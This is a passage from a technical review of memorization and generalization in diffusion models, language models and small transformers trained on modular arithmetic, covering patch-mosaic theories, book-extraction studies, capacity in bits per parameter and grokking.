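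Other researchers describe the matter as less settled. Dodson and colleagues call it an active area of research. Gegenfurtner, Jacobsen and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Memorisation in Generative Models via Riemannian Bayesian Inference*, write that balancing memorization and generalization "remains an open problem". Pai and colleagues say it is under-explored how a model's dependence on its training set changes with scale. The disagreement is smaller than these phrases suggest. Gegenfurtner and colleagues want to reduce copying in a model that has already memorized, and Pai and colleagues want to predict the extent of copying numerically. Marion and Wu can be right about why most output is new without having answered either question. Their explanation is also about averages, so developers cannot use it to identify which individual images a large model will copy.

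### Two networks with no training images in common

Marion and Wu think researchers should now ask what a network learns before it starts to copy. Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) had already provided evidence on this in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*. They trained two networks on separate sets of face photographs, with no images in common, and started both from the same random noise. With up to 100 training images, each network returned a face from its own set. With 1,000, the output still resembled a training face but had distorted regions. With 100,000, the two networks produced nearly the same face, and it did not resemble the images in either training set.

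Two networks that had each memorized their own training faces could not agree in this way, so both must have learned something that the two training sets have in common. This is more direct evidence of generalization than similar losses on training and test images. It does not prove that the networks learned the true distribution of faces, because both could make the same errors. Kadkhodaie and colleagues therefore ask separately how much the result varies with the training sample and how far it is from the truth.

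To study the second question, they examined how trained networks remove noise. Near any input, a network acts as if it split the noisy image into a set of patterns, kept those that stand out from the noise and shrank the rest. In the ideal case, it keeps a fraction s²/(s² + σ²) of a pattern of strength *s*, where σ is the noise level. At a noise level of 1, it keeps 90% of a pattern of strength 3 and 20% of one of strength 0.5. The patterns in trained networks were waves that followed the contours of the image and filled its smooth areas.

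These wave-like patterns suit photographs, so the networks might have learned them from the data. Kadkhodaie and colleagues tested this by training networks on artificial images better suited to other patterns. The networks still used some of the wave-like patterns, which made their denoising worse. On artificial images made of smooth regions with smooth borders, for which wave-like patterns are known to work well, denoising was close to the best possible. The preference is therefore an inductive bias of the networks, and it helps when it suits the images.

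### Mosaics of training patches

Kamb and Ganguli have a more specific theory, which predicts individual images. It applies to convolutional networks, in which each output pixel can depend only on a limited window of the input (locality) and shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount (translation equivariance). Kamb and Ganguli asked which function with both properties has the lowest denoising error.

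The formula resembles the exact minimizer but works on patches. For each pixel, it compares the surrounding patch with every patch of that size, at any position, in the training images. It then averages the central pixels of the training patches, weighting each patch by its similarity. Different parts of a picture can therefore move toward patches from different training images. If the process settles, each pixel has exactly the value at the center of the training patch that best matches its surroundings, and the picture is a mosaic of training patches that fit together locally.

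Their simplest example has a training set of one all-black and one all-white image. The unrestricted minimizer can generate only these two. With windows of 3 by 3 pixels, a generated image can contain both colors if each pixel has the majority color of its own window. Vertical stripes at least two pixels wide satisfy this rule if the edges of the image wrap around. A single black pixel on a white background does not, because eight of the nine pixels in its window are white. Although the network was trained on only two images, the number it can generate grows exponentially with image size.

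To test the theory, Kamb and Ganguli started their formula and a trained network from the same noise and compared the resulting images. They measured agreement by r², which is 1 for a perfect match. For the better of two architectures, the median r² in their detailed results was 0.94 on handwritten digits, 0.93 on pictures of clothing, 0.90 on CIFAR-10 and 0.96 on faces. The paper's abstract gives higher figures for clothing (0.94) and CIFAR-10 (0.95). The theory contains no trained network, but they fitted one setting, the window size at each noise level, to the trained networks. The windows shrank from large at high noise to less than about five pixels near the end.

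The small final windows also explain why the trained networks sometimes drew trousers with three legs or shirts with three sleeves, a familiar kind of defect in generated pictures. Distant parts of the picture develop independently near the end of the process, so nothing ensures that the number of legs or sleeves is right. The formula produced the same mistakes from the same noise.

Most modern image generators also use attention, which violates the assumption of locality by letting distant parts of an image influence one another directly. For a CIFAR-10 model with attention, the theory's median r² fell to 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the exact minimizer. The network often seemed to turn the predicted mosaic into a coherent object against a smoother background. The theory therefore describes part of what such a model does but does not explain where the coherence comes from. *Towards a Mechanistic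 Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization*, a 2024 paper with a related patch-based theory, also found that averages over training patches match trained networks better than the exact minimizer does at low and moderate noise.

*A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (Bechara, Neogi and colleagues, 2026) extended the theory to models whose data consist of values from a fixed list, such as words or a few shades of gray. Noise replaces some of these values at random. The best local rule again compares patches, but it measures their similarity by counting the positions where they differ. On black-and-white digits with windows of 5 by 5 pixels, the rule and a trained network gave the same most likely value 99.12% of the time. On CIFAR-10 with eight possible values, agreement fell from 92.24% with 3 by 3 windows to 82.48% with 7 by 7. Larger windows and longer lists of values make far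 more patches possible, so fewer of them have a close match in the training set. The theory gives little guidance on what a network does in those cases.

In another kind of discrete model, noise hides values instead of changing them. The theoretical rule then uses only training patches that match every visible value, so it gives no output when no patch matches, although trained networks still do. Bechara and colleagues could approximate the networks' outputs by also counting imperfect matches, but they had to adjust how much those matches counted to fit each network. Their results for these models therefore support the theory less strongly than a prediction would.

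### Whether locality comes from the network or the data

Kamb and Ganguli attribute locality to the architecture. Lukoianov and colleagues (2025) instead trace it to the statistics of the images, as the survey *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026) describes. They studied the Wiener filter, the best denoiser that uses only weighted sums of pixels. Its weights follow from how strongly each pair of pixels varies together across the training set. The filter relies mostly on nearby pixels for natural images, but also uses distant ones for aligned faces, where each feature has a usual place. Trained networks show the same differences.

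Lukoianov and colleagues also altered these statistics by making changes to the training images that were too slight to see. The networks then learned to rely on different pixels. This is good evidence that the data shape locality, because the architecture did not have to change. The Wiener filter predicted the outputs of trained networks better than recent formulas built on the exact minimizer. The most accurate formula so far combines Kamb and Ganguli's approach with locality taken from the data.

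One of Kamb and Ganguli's own results fits this account. They used two convolutional architectures, a ResNet with windows of at most 17 by 17 pixels and a U-Net whose windows could cover the whole image. On most image sets, the U-Net behaved as if it had no information about where in the picture a patch was, except near the edges. On faces, it used each patch's position and produced better-structured images. The U-Net's architecture allowed it to use position in every case, so the difference must have come from the data. Architecture can impose locality, as it does in the ResNet, but a network can also learn it because nearby pixels are the most informative.

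### Memorization short of copying

Counting copies can miss weaker influences of individual training images. In *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2026), Garnier-Brun, Biggio and colleagues looked for these influences by comparing networks trained on separate sets of images, as Kadkhodaie and colleagues had done, but they made the comparison throughout training. They trained 15 networks, each on 1,024 small gray faces, and generated images from the same starting noise. The networks' outputs at first became more alike, then grew apart again while the loss on test images was still falling. By the time the test loss reached its minimum, some generated faces closely resembled a face in the network's own training set without reproducing it. By the one-third rule, copies never exceeded 0.1% of the generated images.

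Growing differences between networks could also come from random errors. Garnier-Brun and colleagues therefore gave pairs of networks noisy images of faces, some that one network had trained on and some that neither had seen. Early in training, the two networks' outputs differed equally for both kinds of face. Later, the size of the difference depended on whether one network had trained on the face, which suggests that the training images themselves influenced the outputs.

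Experiments on artificial data with a known structure suggest how a network can keep improving on new examples while becoming more dependent on its training examples. The networks first learned coarse features, which were the same whatever the training sample. They later learned finer features, which depended more on particular training examples but still made the networks more accurate on average. The common practice of stopping training when the test loss is lowest gives the best average denoising, but that may be too late when the training data are private, such as medical images.

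Kaiser and Kollmann found related effects in larger models trained on CIFAR and ImageNet. The models removed noise from training images more accurately than from unseen ones, mainly at middle noise levels. This difference grew with training time and model size and shrank with the size of the training set. As the models generated images, their intermediate estimates also came to resemble training images more than unseen images of the same class. Similarity to the unseen images did not fall, so the models were not simply losing the general pattern.

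### Copying by released generators

Some widely used generators also copy their training images. Gu and colleagues cite 2023 work by Carlini and colleagues, who extracted a few training images from Stable Diffusion. Garnier-Brun and colleagues cite the same work for near-exact copies from Imagen, a Google model with no reported signs of overfitting. A generator can thus copy a few training images even when it would not copy a typical one.

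Duplicates are one reason to expect such exceptions. Large collections of web images often contain the same picture many times, and the exact minimizer gives a picture more weight the more often it occurs. In the one-pixel example, the minimizer returns 0 for an input of 0, which lies midway between the training points −1 and +1. If +1 occurs 100 times and −1 only once, it returns 0.98. A network also lowers its training loss far more by storing a picture that occurs 100 times than by storing one that occurs once. The full-batch experiment of Bonnaire and colleagues does not contradict this, because it repeated all images equally often. Kadkhodaie and colleagues removed duplicates from their face images before dividing them into separate sets.

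Captions may add to the risk of memorization in text-to-image generators. A caption limits which training images are relevant, much as the random labels did in Gu and colleagues' experiment. If a detailed caption occurs with only one picture, the exact minimizer for that caption returns that picture at every noise level, however many other images the training set contains.

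## Language models and the texts they can recite

A language model is a network that takes a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next token. To write text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and repeats. Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that use attention to combine information from earlier tokens. Models learn facts, styles and even general traits from their training text, but the loss in the first and longest stage of training measures only how well they predict the next token.

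### The exact minimizer of the next-token loss

The loss on each token in the training text is −log₂ *p*, the number of bits needed to encode the token, where *p* is the probability the model gave it. A token given a probability of 1 has a loss of zero. The training loss is the average over all tokens.

On a fixed collection of documents, the best prediction gives each possible next token a probability equal to the fraction of times it follows the preceding text in that collection. If four documents begin with "The cat sat on the", and the next word is "mat" in three of them and "rug" in one, the best probabilities are 75% and 25%, which give an average loss of 0.81 bits. After a few more words, usually only one document still matches, and the best prediction gives the next token in that document a probability of 1.

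A model that exactly minimized the training loss would therefore generate word-for-word copies of randomly chosen training documents. If it were trained on a million different documents, its loss on each would total about 20 bits (log₂ of a million), all of it in the opening words, before only one document matches. How close a real model can come to this depends on how much it can store.

### Bits per parameter

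Morris and colleagues measured how much transformers can store by training them on random strings, which have no general pattern to learn. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from a list of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each string 704. They trained models with between 100,000 and 20 million parameters on increasingly large sets of strings and added up the bits each model stored. The total rose with the number of strings and then leveled off. For a model with 6.86 million parameters, it leveled off at about 25 million bits, the content of about 36,000 strings.

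Across models, the limit on memorization was about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each weight with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. These figures are lower bounds on capacity, because gradient descent may not find the weights that store the most.

The researchers then trained models on deduplicated web text. As the training set grew, the information that a model stored about particular texts rose until it filled the model's capacity, and then fell. The loss on new text rose as the training set approached the capacity and dropped once it exceeded it, a pattern known as double descent. This may be because a model without room to store each text separately can lower its loss further only by using what the texts have in common. With very small training sets, models could complete every training passage from its first 32 tokens. With the largest sets, they completed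 training passages hardly more often than unseen ones, so Morris and colleagues attribute the correct completions that remained to generalization.

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Meta trained a Llama 3 model of this size on 15 trillion tokens, which leaves about 0.002 bits of storage per token, or 0.1 bits for a passage of 50 tokens. This is a long extrapolation, because Morris and colleagues measured capacity only in models of up to 20 million parameters. They tested a prediction about membership inference, derived from those measurements, on models of up to 1.5 billion parameters.

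Other experiments give lower figures. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, estimate 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter for random binary sequences. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.78 bits per parameter for the small transformers used in arithmetic experiments. The figure also depends on the amount of training. In earlier work by Allen-Zhu and Li, cited by Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, transformers stored 2 bits per parameter after seeing each fact 1,000 times, but 1 bit after 100 times.

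Basareh and colleagues also challenge the idea that capacity grows in proportion to the number of parameters. They trained one-layer transformers on up to 49,920 random facts and found that the smallest width that allowed perfect recall grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. However, their parameter count leaves out the embedding table, which has a list of trainable numbers for every entity and grows with the number of facts. A weight can't hold more bits than the computer uses to store it, so with enough facts most of the information would have to be in that table. If the table is counted, their result may be compatible with a roughly fixed number of bits per parameter.

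### Books in the weights

Some texts can take up far more than the average of 0.002 bits per token. Suppose a model needs 2 stored bits per token, on top of its general knowledge of English, to recite a novel of 100,000 tokens. The novel would then take up 200,000 bits, less than a hundred-thousandth of the 8-billion-parameter model's capacity.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, looked for such cases in 14 models and 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers had used for training. The researchers took a 100-token passage starting at every tenth character of each book and computed the probability that a model, given the first 50 tokens, would produce exactly the next 50. They counted the second half as extractable if the probability was at least 0.1%. This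 is a demanding test, because even a model that gave each correct token a probability of 90% would produce all 50 only 0.5% of the time. They also tested a novel published after Llama 3.1 was trained. Apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, no passage in it reached a probability of even 10⁻¹³ percent.

Most models had memorized little of most books. Even for Llama 3.1 70B, which had memorized the most, only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3 were extractable. But the amount memorized varied widely between books. The table shows how much of the text lies in passages with an extraction probability of at least 1% for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and for *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta over its training data.

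| Model | *Harry Potter* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 0.38% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 0.27% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.34% |

At the 0.1% threshold, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 96% of the Harry Potter book. Given the first few words, it generated a nearly exact copy of all 304 pages, though the researchers' program had to supply the chapter headings because the model tended to stop at the end of each chapter. On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, the copy scored 0.992, and most of the differences were in formatting.

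A model may have memorized more of a book than an extraction test shows. In Llama 3.1 70B, the extractable share of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* rose from about 12.5% to nearly 80% when Cooper and colleagues gave the model 800 tokens of context instead of 50. Tests can also overstate memorization. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, rejects another paper's claim that models can reproduce 85% to 90% of some books, because that paper counted matches of only five words. The usual minimum is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. Cooper also distinguishes what a model's weights contain from what the model outputs. Training a model not to recite a text does not remove the text from its weights.

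### Repetition

Repetition probably explains much of the difference between the two novels. Storing a text that occurs many times in the training data lowers the training loss more than storing one that occurs once, as with duplicate pictures in an image generator's training set. In *Beloved*, the seven largest models had memorized the same two regions, and both contain quotations that many websites repeat.

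Popular books might also be easier to memorize because so many other texts discuss them. To separate the possible causes, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained the *Hubble* models, which have 1 or 8 billion parameters, on 100 or 500 billion tokens of web text. They inserted book passages, biographies and test questions, and chose at random how often each would occur, from 0 to 256 times. Memorization increased with the number of copies. With 16 copies of an invented biography, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller corpus could pick out a missing detail with close to 100% accuracy, given the rest of the text. The same number of copies had less effect in the larger corpus, so memorization also depends on the share of the training data that a text makes up.

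Once the number of copies was controlled for, a book's popularity made little difference to how well the models memorized it. The 1-billion-parameter model memorized passages from popular and unpopular books about equally well, and the 8-billion-parameter model did only slightly better on the popular ones. This suggests that the Llama models memorized *Harry Potter* so well mainly because their training data contained many copies of its text. Popularity might matter more in a 70-billion-parameter model, which Wei and colleagues did not test.

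Memorization also depended on when the researchers inserted the texts. The final model had forgotten texts inserted only in the first quarter of training. Inserting texts only in the last quarter led to more memorization than spreading them over the whole run.

*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for the forgetting. The researchers took passages that the Pythia models could recite and calculated how training on other text changed the loss on them. For passages that occurred more than five times in the training data, the other text tended to push the loss back up, so the model needed repeated exposure to keep them. For memorized passages that occurred five times or fewer, the other text had almost no effect on average, which suggests that training had stored them in a way that later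 updates did not disturb. The comparison used only 32 passages of each kind, and the researchers had to simulate the training steps from saved versions of the models.

Some of these rare cases may not be memorization. According to *Position* (2026), a review of research on training dynamics, models that seem to have memorized a text after seeing it once have often reconstructed it from a template or frequent patterns.

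### Why larger models need fewer repetitions

In the Hubble experiments, the larger models memorized texts after fewer repetitions. Larger models predict language better, so they may have less left to memorize in each text. Their greater capacity alone does not explain the result, because a model that can store more in total does not necessarily store more at each training step.

Nguyen and colleagues ruled out this second explanation by training models on random sequences of 100 bits, some much more frequent than others. Larger models still memorized sequences earlier. Within a single run, a model usually memorized the rarer sequences later, but it needed fewer presentations to memorize them than it had needed for the common ones. The models had become better at memorizing during training, which the researchers call meta-memorization.

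To confirm this, they replaced all the sequences with new random ones after 40,000 steps. Accuracy fell to chance but recovered much faster than it had risen at the start, and the largest one-layer model learned some of the new sequences from a single presentation. The networks had thus learned a general skill of memorizing, even though the data had no pattern. The researchers attribute the improvement partly to the attention layers learning to produce a signal that identifies any sequence, including new ones, while the other layers store what comes next in particular sequences. When they combined the attention weights from the end of training with the other weights from before the switch, the model regained some of its memory of the old sequences.

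It is less clear how far this applies to ordinary text. Eichin and colleagues found that larger Pythia models forget less but do not memorize faster, which contradicts earlier results by Tirumala and colleagues. Better retention alone could reduce the number of repetitions a model needs to memorize a text.

### Feldman's argument for memorizing rare examples

Memorization can also improve performance on new examples. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) argues that the best possible classifier has to memorize some training labels when the data have a long tail of rare kinds of example that together make up a large share of the total.

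Suppose a collection of 50,000 bird photographs contains one picture of an unusual species. The species might account for about one in 50,000 future photographs, in which case remembering its label will help, or it might be so rare that it never appears again. One picture is not enough to tell these cases apart, so a learner must memorize both kinds to get the first kind right. It must also memorize any wrong label on such a picture, because it has no similar pictures with which to correct the label.

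Feldman calculates what it costs not to fit these examples. If a kind of example has frequency α, the probability that it occurs exactly once among *n* examples is proportional to α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹. The average frequency of the kinds that occur exactly once is therefore

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹],

where E is the average over the possible frequencies. Each such example that a learner fails to fit adds at least τ₁ to its expected error on new data, compared with the best possible learner. In Feldman's numerical case, there are 50,000 kinds, the *i*-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to 1/*i*, and *n* is also 50,000. This gives a τ₁ of about 0.47/*n*. About 17% of the training examples are the only one of their kind, so ignoring them raises the error by about 7 percentage points. With ten equally common classes, the lowest possible error is about 15%.

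The argument assumes that the learner does not know in advance how frequent each kind of example is and cannot work out a rare example's label from the other examples. If a general rule gives the right label, the learner does not need to memorize that label.

In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested the theory on images. They defined the memorization of a training example's label as how much more likely a network is to predict that label when trained with the example than without it. To estimate this for ImageNet, they trained 2,000 networks, each on a random 70% of the images. About 32% of the training images had a memorization score of at least 0.3. Removing these images lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number of random images.

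They also found 1,641 pairs in which a memorized training image noticeably improved accuracy on a particular test image, usually one that looked similar. These pairs involved 1,462 test images, or 2.92% of the test set, and for 1,298 of them only one training image had such an effect. The results support Feldman's mechanism, but the benefit is modest. The memorized images were only slightly more useful than random ones, perhaps because, as the theory predicts, they included outliers and wrong labels. According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), it is also unclear how far the theory applies to more typical datasets.

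Memorizing examples can also help a network handle new combinations of them. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, trained networks to add the values of three pictured symbols, some of which occurred only once in training. A network that processed each picture separately could add two of these rare symbols even though they had never appeared together in training. Networks that had not memorized the rare symbols, or that processed all three pictures as one, did much worse.

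Language models store a lot of information about rare text. Morris and colleagues found that a model with 20 million parameters, trained mostly on English text without duplicates, stored the most information about passages with rare words. It could recite one Japanese passage from a single token. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, examined whether such storage is useful. They removed the components of OLMo 2 7B's weights that had a weak average effect on the loss and kept those that had a strong effect across many texts. The edited model recited far fewer training passages. It also became worse at arithmetic and at recalling facts, but not at logical reasoning or at finding facts in a text it was given.

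This fits Feldman's argument if a fact, such as the capital of a small country, counts as a rare example that no general rule can supply. But it does not show that reciting passages is useful. The edit may have damaged both facts and passages only because the model stores them in similar components. Feldman's theorem concerns the labels of rare examples, and a label takes far less information to remember than a page of text. The theorem also does not explain why Llama 3.1 70B can recite *Harry Potter*, which is probably very common in its training data.

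## Small transformers trained on modular arithmetic

Feldman's argument for memorization does not apply to modular arithmetic, where one short rule determines every label. To add two numbers modulo 113, one adds them as usual and subtracts 113 if the result is 113 or more, so 100 + 50 gives 37. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 such sums. Researchers train a small transformer on some of them and test it on the rest. The network receives each number as a separate symbol, with no information about size or order, so it can learn how the numbers are related only from the sums.

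Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained a transformer on half of all divisions modulo 97. Its training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half barely improved for about 100,000 steps and came close to perfect only after nearly 1,000,000. They called this late generalization grokking. A lookup table and the rule of division fit the training examples equally well.

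Grokking took longer with less data. Power and colleagues also trained networks on a related task, combining rearrangements of five objects. When the networks saw about 25% to 30% of all cases, removing one percentage point of the data raised the median time to generalize by 40% to 50%. With much larger training sets, training and test accuracy rose almost together. Some rules were too hard to find in the time available. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, networks only memorized their examples, even when trained on 95% of all cases.

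### The algorithm inside a trained network

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the sums modulo 113 and analyzed its weights to work out how it adds. The network places the numbers around a circle and adds them as angles, much like adding hours on a clock face.

It first turns each number *a* into the point (cos *wa*, sin *wa*) on the unit circle, where *w* = 2π*k*/113. The whole number *k* is a frequency, which sets how far around the circle each number is from the one before. At frequency 14, the step is 14/113 of a turn. If we leave out full turns, 100 lies at 0.389 of a turn and 50 at 0.195.

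The middle layers then combine the two points using the standard identities

cos *w*(*a* + *b*) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb*

sin *w*(*a* + *b*) = sin *wa* cos *wb* + cos *wa* sin *wb*.

The result is the point for the sum, at 0.584 of a turn. The number 37 lies at the same point, because adding or subtracting 113 moves a point by a whole number of turns. The output layer then scores each possible answer *c* as cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*), which is 1 for the right answer and less for all others.

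At a single frequency, some wrong answers score almost as well as the correct answer, 37. For example, the answer 45 scores 0.998 at frequency 14. The network therefore adds the scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). At frequency 35, the answer 45 scores −0.99. If all five counted equally, 37 would score 5 in total and 45 about 1.4.

Nanda and colleagues checked this account by deleting parts of the network's output. Deleting any one of the five frequencies raised the loss considerably, while deleting everything except the five lowered it by 70%.

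They also used these frequencies to follow the algorithm through training. For the first 1,400 epochs (passes through the training data), the network memorized the training examples and did not use the frequencies. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, it gradually came to rely on the circular algorithm for those examples, although the training and test losses stayed flat. Only after that did the test loss drop suddenly, as the memorized solution disappeared from the weights. Someone who looked only at the two losses at epoch 9,000 would have concluded that the network had only memorized, although the general algorithm was already largely in place.

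The data do not determine which general algorithm a network learns either. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier work in which different training settings led to qualitatively different mechanisms for modular addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that transformers turn modular multiplication into addition. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. A network that represents these exponents as angles can multiply the numbers by adding the angles.

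### Why weight decay can favor the general solution

Most of these experiments use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, argue that it favors whichever solution needs smaller weights. Even after a network gets every training answer right, it can lower its loss by raising the scores of the right answers, but this usually takes larger weights, and weight decay limits their growth. A circuit, meaning the part of a network that carries out one method, is efficient if it produces high scores with small weights. If the general circuit is more efficient than the memorizing one, training can reduce both the loss and the weights by strengthening the general circuit and weakening the memorizing one. Generalization is delayed because the general circuit takes longer to learn.

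Varma and colleagues tested this explanation in a simulation that replaced the two circuits with fixed tables of answers. Grokking disappeared in two variants of the simulation. The simulated network never generalized if they made the general table less efficient, and it generalized at once if they let both tables gain strength equally fast.

The memorizing circuit should become less efficient as the training set grows, because it has to store each new example, while the general circuit already handles it. As the training set grew, real networks trained on random labels did need larger weights to reach the same scores, but networks that used the circular algorithm did not. Memorizing should therefore be the more efficient solution below some critical number of examples.

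This led to the surprising prediction that a network which has already generalized will return to memorizing if it continues training on a small enough part of its data. Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking. They trained networks on all 12,769 sums and then on small subsets. Below a certain subset size, test accuracy fell sharply from 100% to nearly zero. As they had also predicted, this threshold did not depend on the strength of the weight decay. The networks lost the general solution even though it gave the right answer for every example in the smaller set.

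Close to the critical size, the two circuits should be about equally efficient, so a network might end up with a mixture of both. Varma and colleagues looked for this partial grokking by training 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 sums. At least six ended with intermediate test accuracy, including one at 83%. This is weaker support than the ungrokking result, because the theory is also consistent with every network settling on one circuit. The critical size also varies. Networks trained from scratch on about 2,000 sums could end at a test accuracy of about 70%, while networks that had generalized before reached the same level with 800 to 1,000. Varma and colleagues therefore call the concept of a critical size oversimplified.

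### Training on wrong answers

Weight decay can also make a network fit its training examples less well and follow the rule more closely. Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To grok or not to grok*, trained two-layer networks on half of all sums after replacing 35% of the training answers with random ones. Without weight decay, the networks learned the wrong answers and still got nearly all the test sums right. With enough weight decay, they got 100% of the test sums right but matched only about 65% of the training answers, because they gave the correct sum where the training answer was wrong.

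A network that exactly minimized the training loss would have reproduced the wrong answers. The general solution had a higher training loss than memorization, but the networks learned it anyway. In networks that had learned the general solution and also memorized the wrong answers, Doshi and colleagues could partly separate the two by removing the units whose weights lacked the general solution's wave-like pattern. This erased many of the memorized wrong answers and left test accuracy high.

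### Grokking without weight decay

The efficiency account cannot be complete, because Power and colleagues' million-step run used no weight decay. Nanda and colleagues' networks, however, did not grok without weight decay or some other regularizer. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports grokking on modular addition and subtraction without weight decay, even as the norm of the weights kept rising. In *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025), a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values also led to grokking, and the ordinary norm again increased as the network generalized, so grokking does not require small weights in the usual sense.

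Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent itself has a similar effect to weight decay, only slower. Consistent with this, Doshi and colleagues found that networks trained without any regularizer corrected some of the wrong labels when they had enough training data. This result shows that something in training other than a regularizer favors the rule, but does not identify it.

In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer networks without attention on modular addition and rescaled the weights after every step to keep the norm constant. The networks grokked at every norm in the main test range, from 15% below to 15% above the value at which they normally grok. The time they took grew exponentially with the norm, roughly doubling for each additional 10%. In these networks, the norm therefore affected only the timing of generalization.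 This is compatible with the efficiency account, since at a fixed norm the more efficient circuit still produces higher scores and a lower loss. The result does not hold for all architectures, because the overall size of the weights matters much less in a transformer with normalization layers, which rescale the signals inside the network.

### How model size affects which solution comes first

The efficiency account is mainly about which solution a network ends up with. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye study which solution it reaches first, and how this depends on its size. Networks well above the size needed to memorize the training set still generalized without any delay, although one might expect a network to memorize first as soon as it has room. For division modulo 113, there are 113 × 112 = 12,656 possible pairs, since division by zero has no answer, and half of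 them, 6,328, form the training set. The network chooses each answer from 115 symbols, the 113 numbers and two signs, so a random label carries log₂ 115, or about 6.85 bits, and the whole set carries about 43,000 bits. Song and Ye's transformers can store about 0.785 bits per parameter, so memorizing the set needs about 55,000 parameters.

To explain this, Song and Ye timed the two processes separately. For memorization, they trained each network on the same number of random examples and counted the epochs until it got 99% of them right. For generalization, they trained it on real divisions and counted the epochs until it got 99% of the held-out pairs right. The table gives the memorization time for each of three network sizes, averaged over two runs with 6,328 random examples.

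| Parameters | Share of capacity the labels take up | Epochs to memorize |
|---|---|---|
| 1,544,000 | 4% | 17 |
| 146,000 | 38% | 814 |
| 114,000 | 49% | 11,070 |

The smallest of these networks has twice the capacity it needs to memorize the labels, but it took more than 10,000 epochs to do so. Song and Ye's fitted formula gives about 230 epochs for a network of this size to generalize. Enough capacity for a lookup table therefore doesn't guarantee that a network will learn one, because gradient descent may find the rule long before it could memorize the labels.

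Song and Ye observed three regimes as they made the networks larger. The smallest networks learned neither the training examples nor the rule. Somewhat larger ones generalized at once. Still larger ones memorized the examples first and generalized later (grokking), because memorization time falls faster with size than generalization time does. Diffusion models, by contrast, generalize before they memorize.

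For ten primes between 97 and 139, Song and Ye compared the network size at which the two times are equal with the smallest size at which all ten runs showed a delay. The two sizes rose together almost perfectly (rank correlation 0.988), but consistent grokking began at a size about 32% smaller than predicted. This is possibly because memorizing random examples only approximates memorizing the real task's examples, where a network may learn part of the rule at the same time. The delays near this boundary were also tiny. With the prime 113, networks of about 138,000 to 155,000 parameters all showed a delay, but the shortest delay in each group of ten runs was two or three epochs. By contrast, Power and colleagues' network took about a thousand times as long to generalize as to memorize.

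### No consistent grokking above a certain prime

A larger prime means more pairs to memorize, so memorization takes longer in a network of a given size. Song and Ye fitted formulas to memorization time and generalization time. Memorization time grows exponentially with the share of the network's capacity that the labels take up, and generalization time falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of parameters. According to these formulas, memorization comes first only within a band of network sizes. In very large networks, generalization time keeps falling while memorization time levels off at about three epochs. The band narrows as the prime grows and vanishes at a prime of about 168 (95% interval 149 to 193), above which no network should grok consistently.

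Song and Ye then trained networks on larger primes. They tested 19 network sizes at both 197 and 199, from about 100,000 to 10 million parameters, and found no size at which all ten runs showed a delay. The same was true at 193. But they found five exceptions above 168: three at 173 and one each at 181 and 191. When they measured the two times directly at primes from 173 to 197, they found that the times still became equal at some network size, which should have been impossible according to the formulas. The evidence therefore supports the trend much better than it supports the exact value of 168.

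The result also depends on counting a network size as grokking only if every run shows a delay. At 197, one size did not count because two of its ten runs showed no delay, although the other eight showed a delay of one or two epochs.

Song and Ye also varied the amount of data while keeping the prime at 197. With fewer training pairs there is less to memorize, so the formulas imply that consistent grokking can return. When they trained on 40%, 30% or 25% of the pairs instead of half, grokking returned in all five runs at some network sizes.

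## Models trained on recorded behavior: driving, robots, chess and orbits

In modular arithmetic, held-out sums show clearly whether a network has learned the rule. But a network trained on recordings of drivers, robots, chess players or planets can predict the next step of held-out recordings very well without having learned what its designers hoped it would.

In behavioral cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, the network trains only on situations that an expert recorded. After training, its own actions determine what it observes next. The training loss doesn't measure how well the network performs when it acts by itself.

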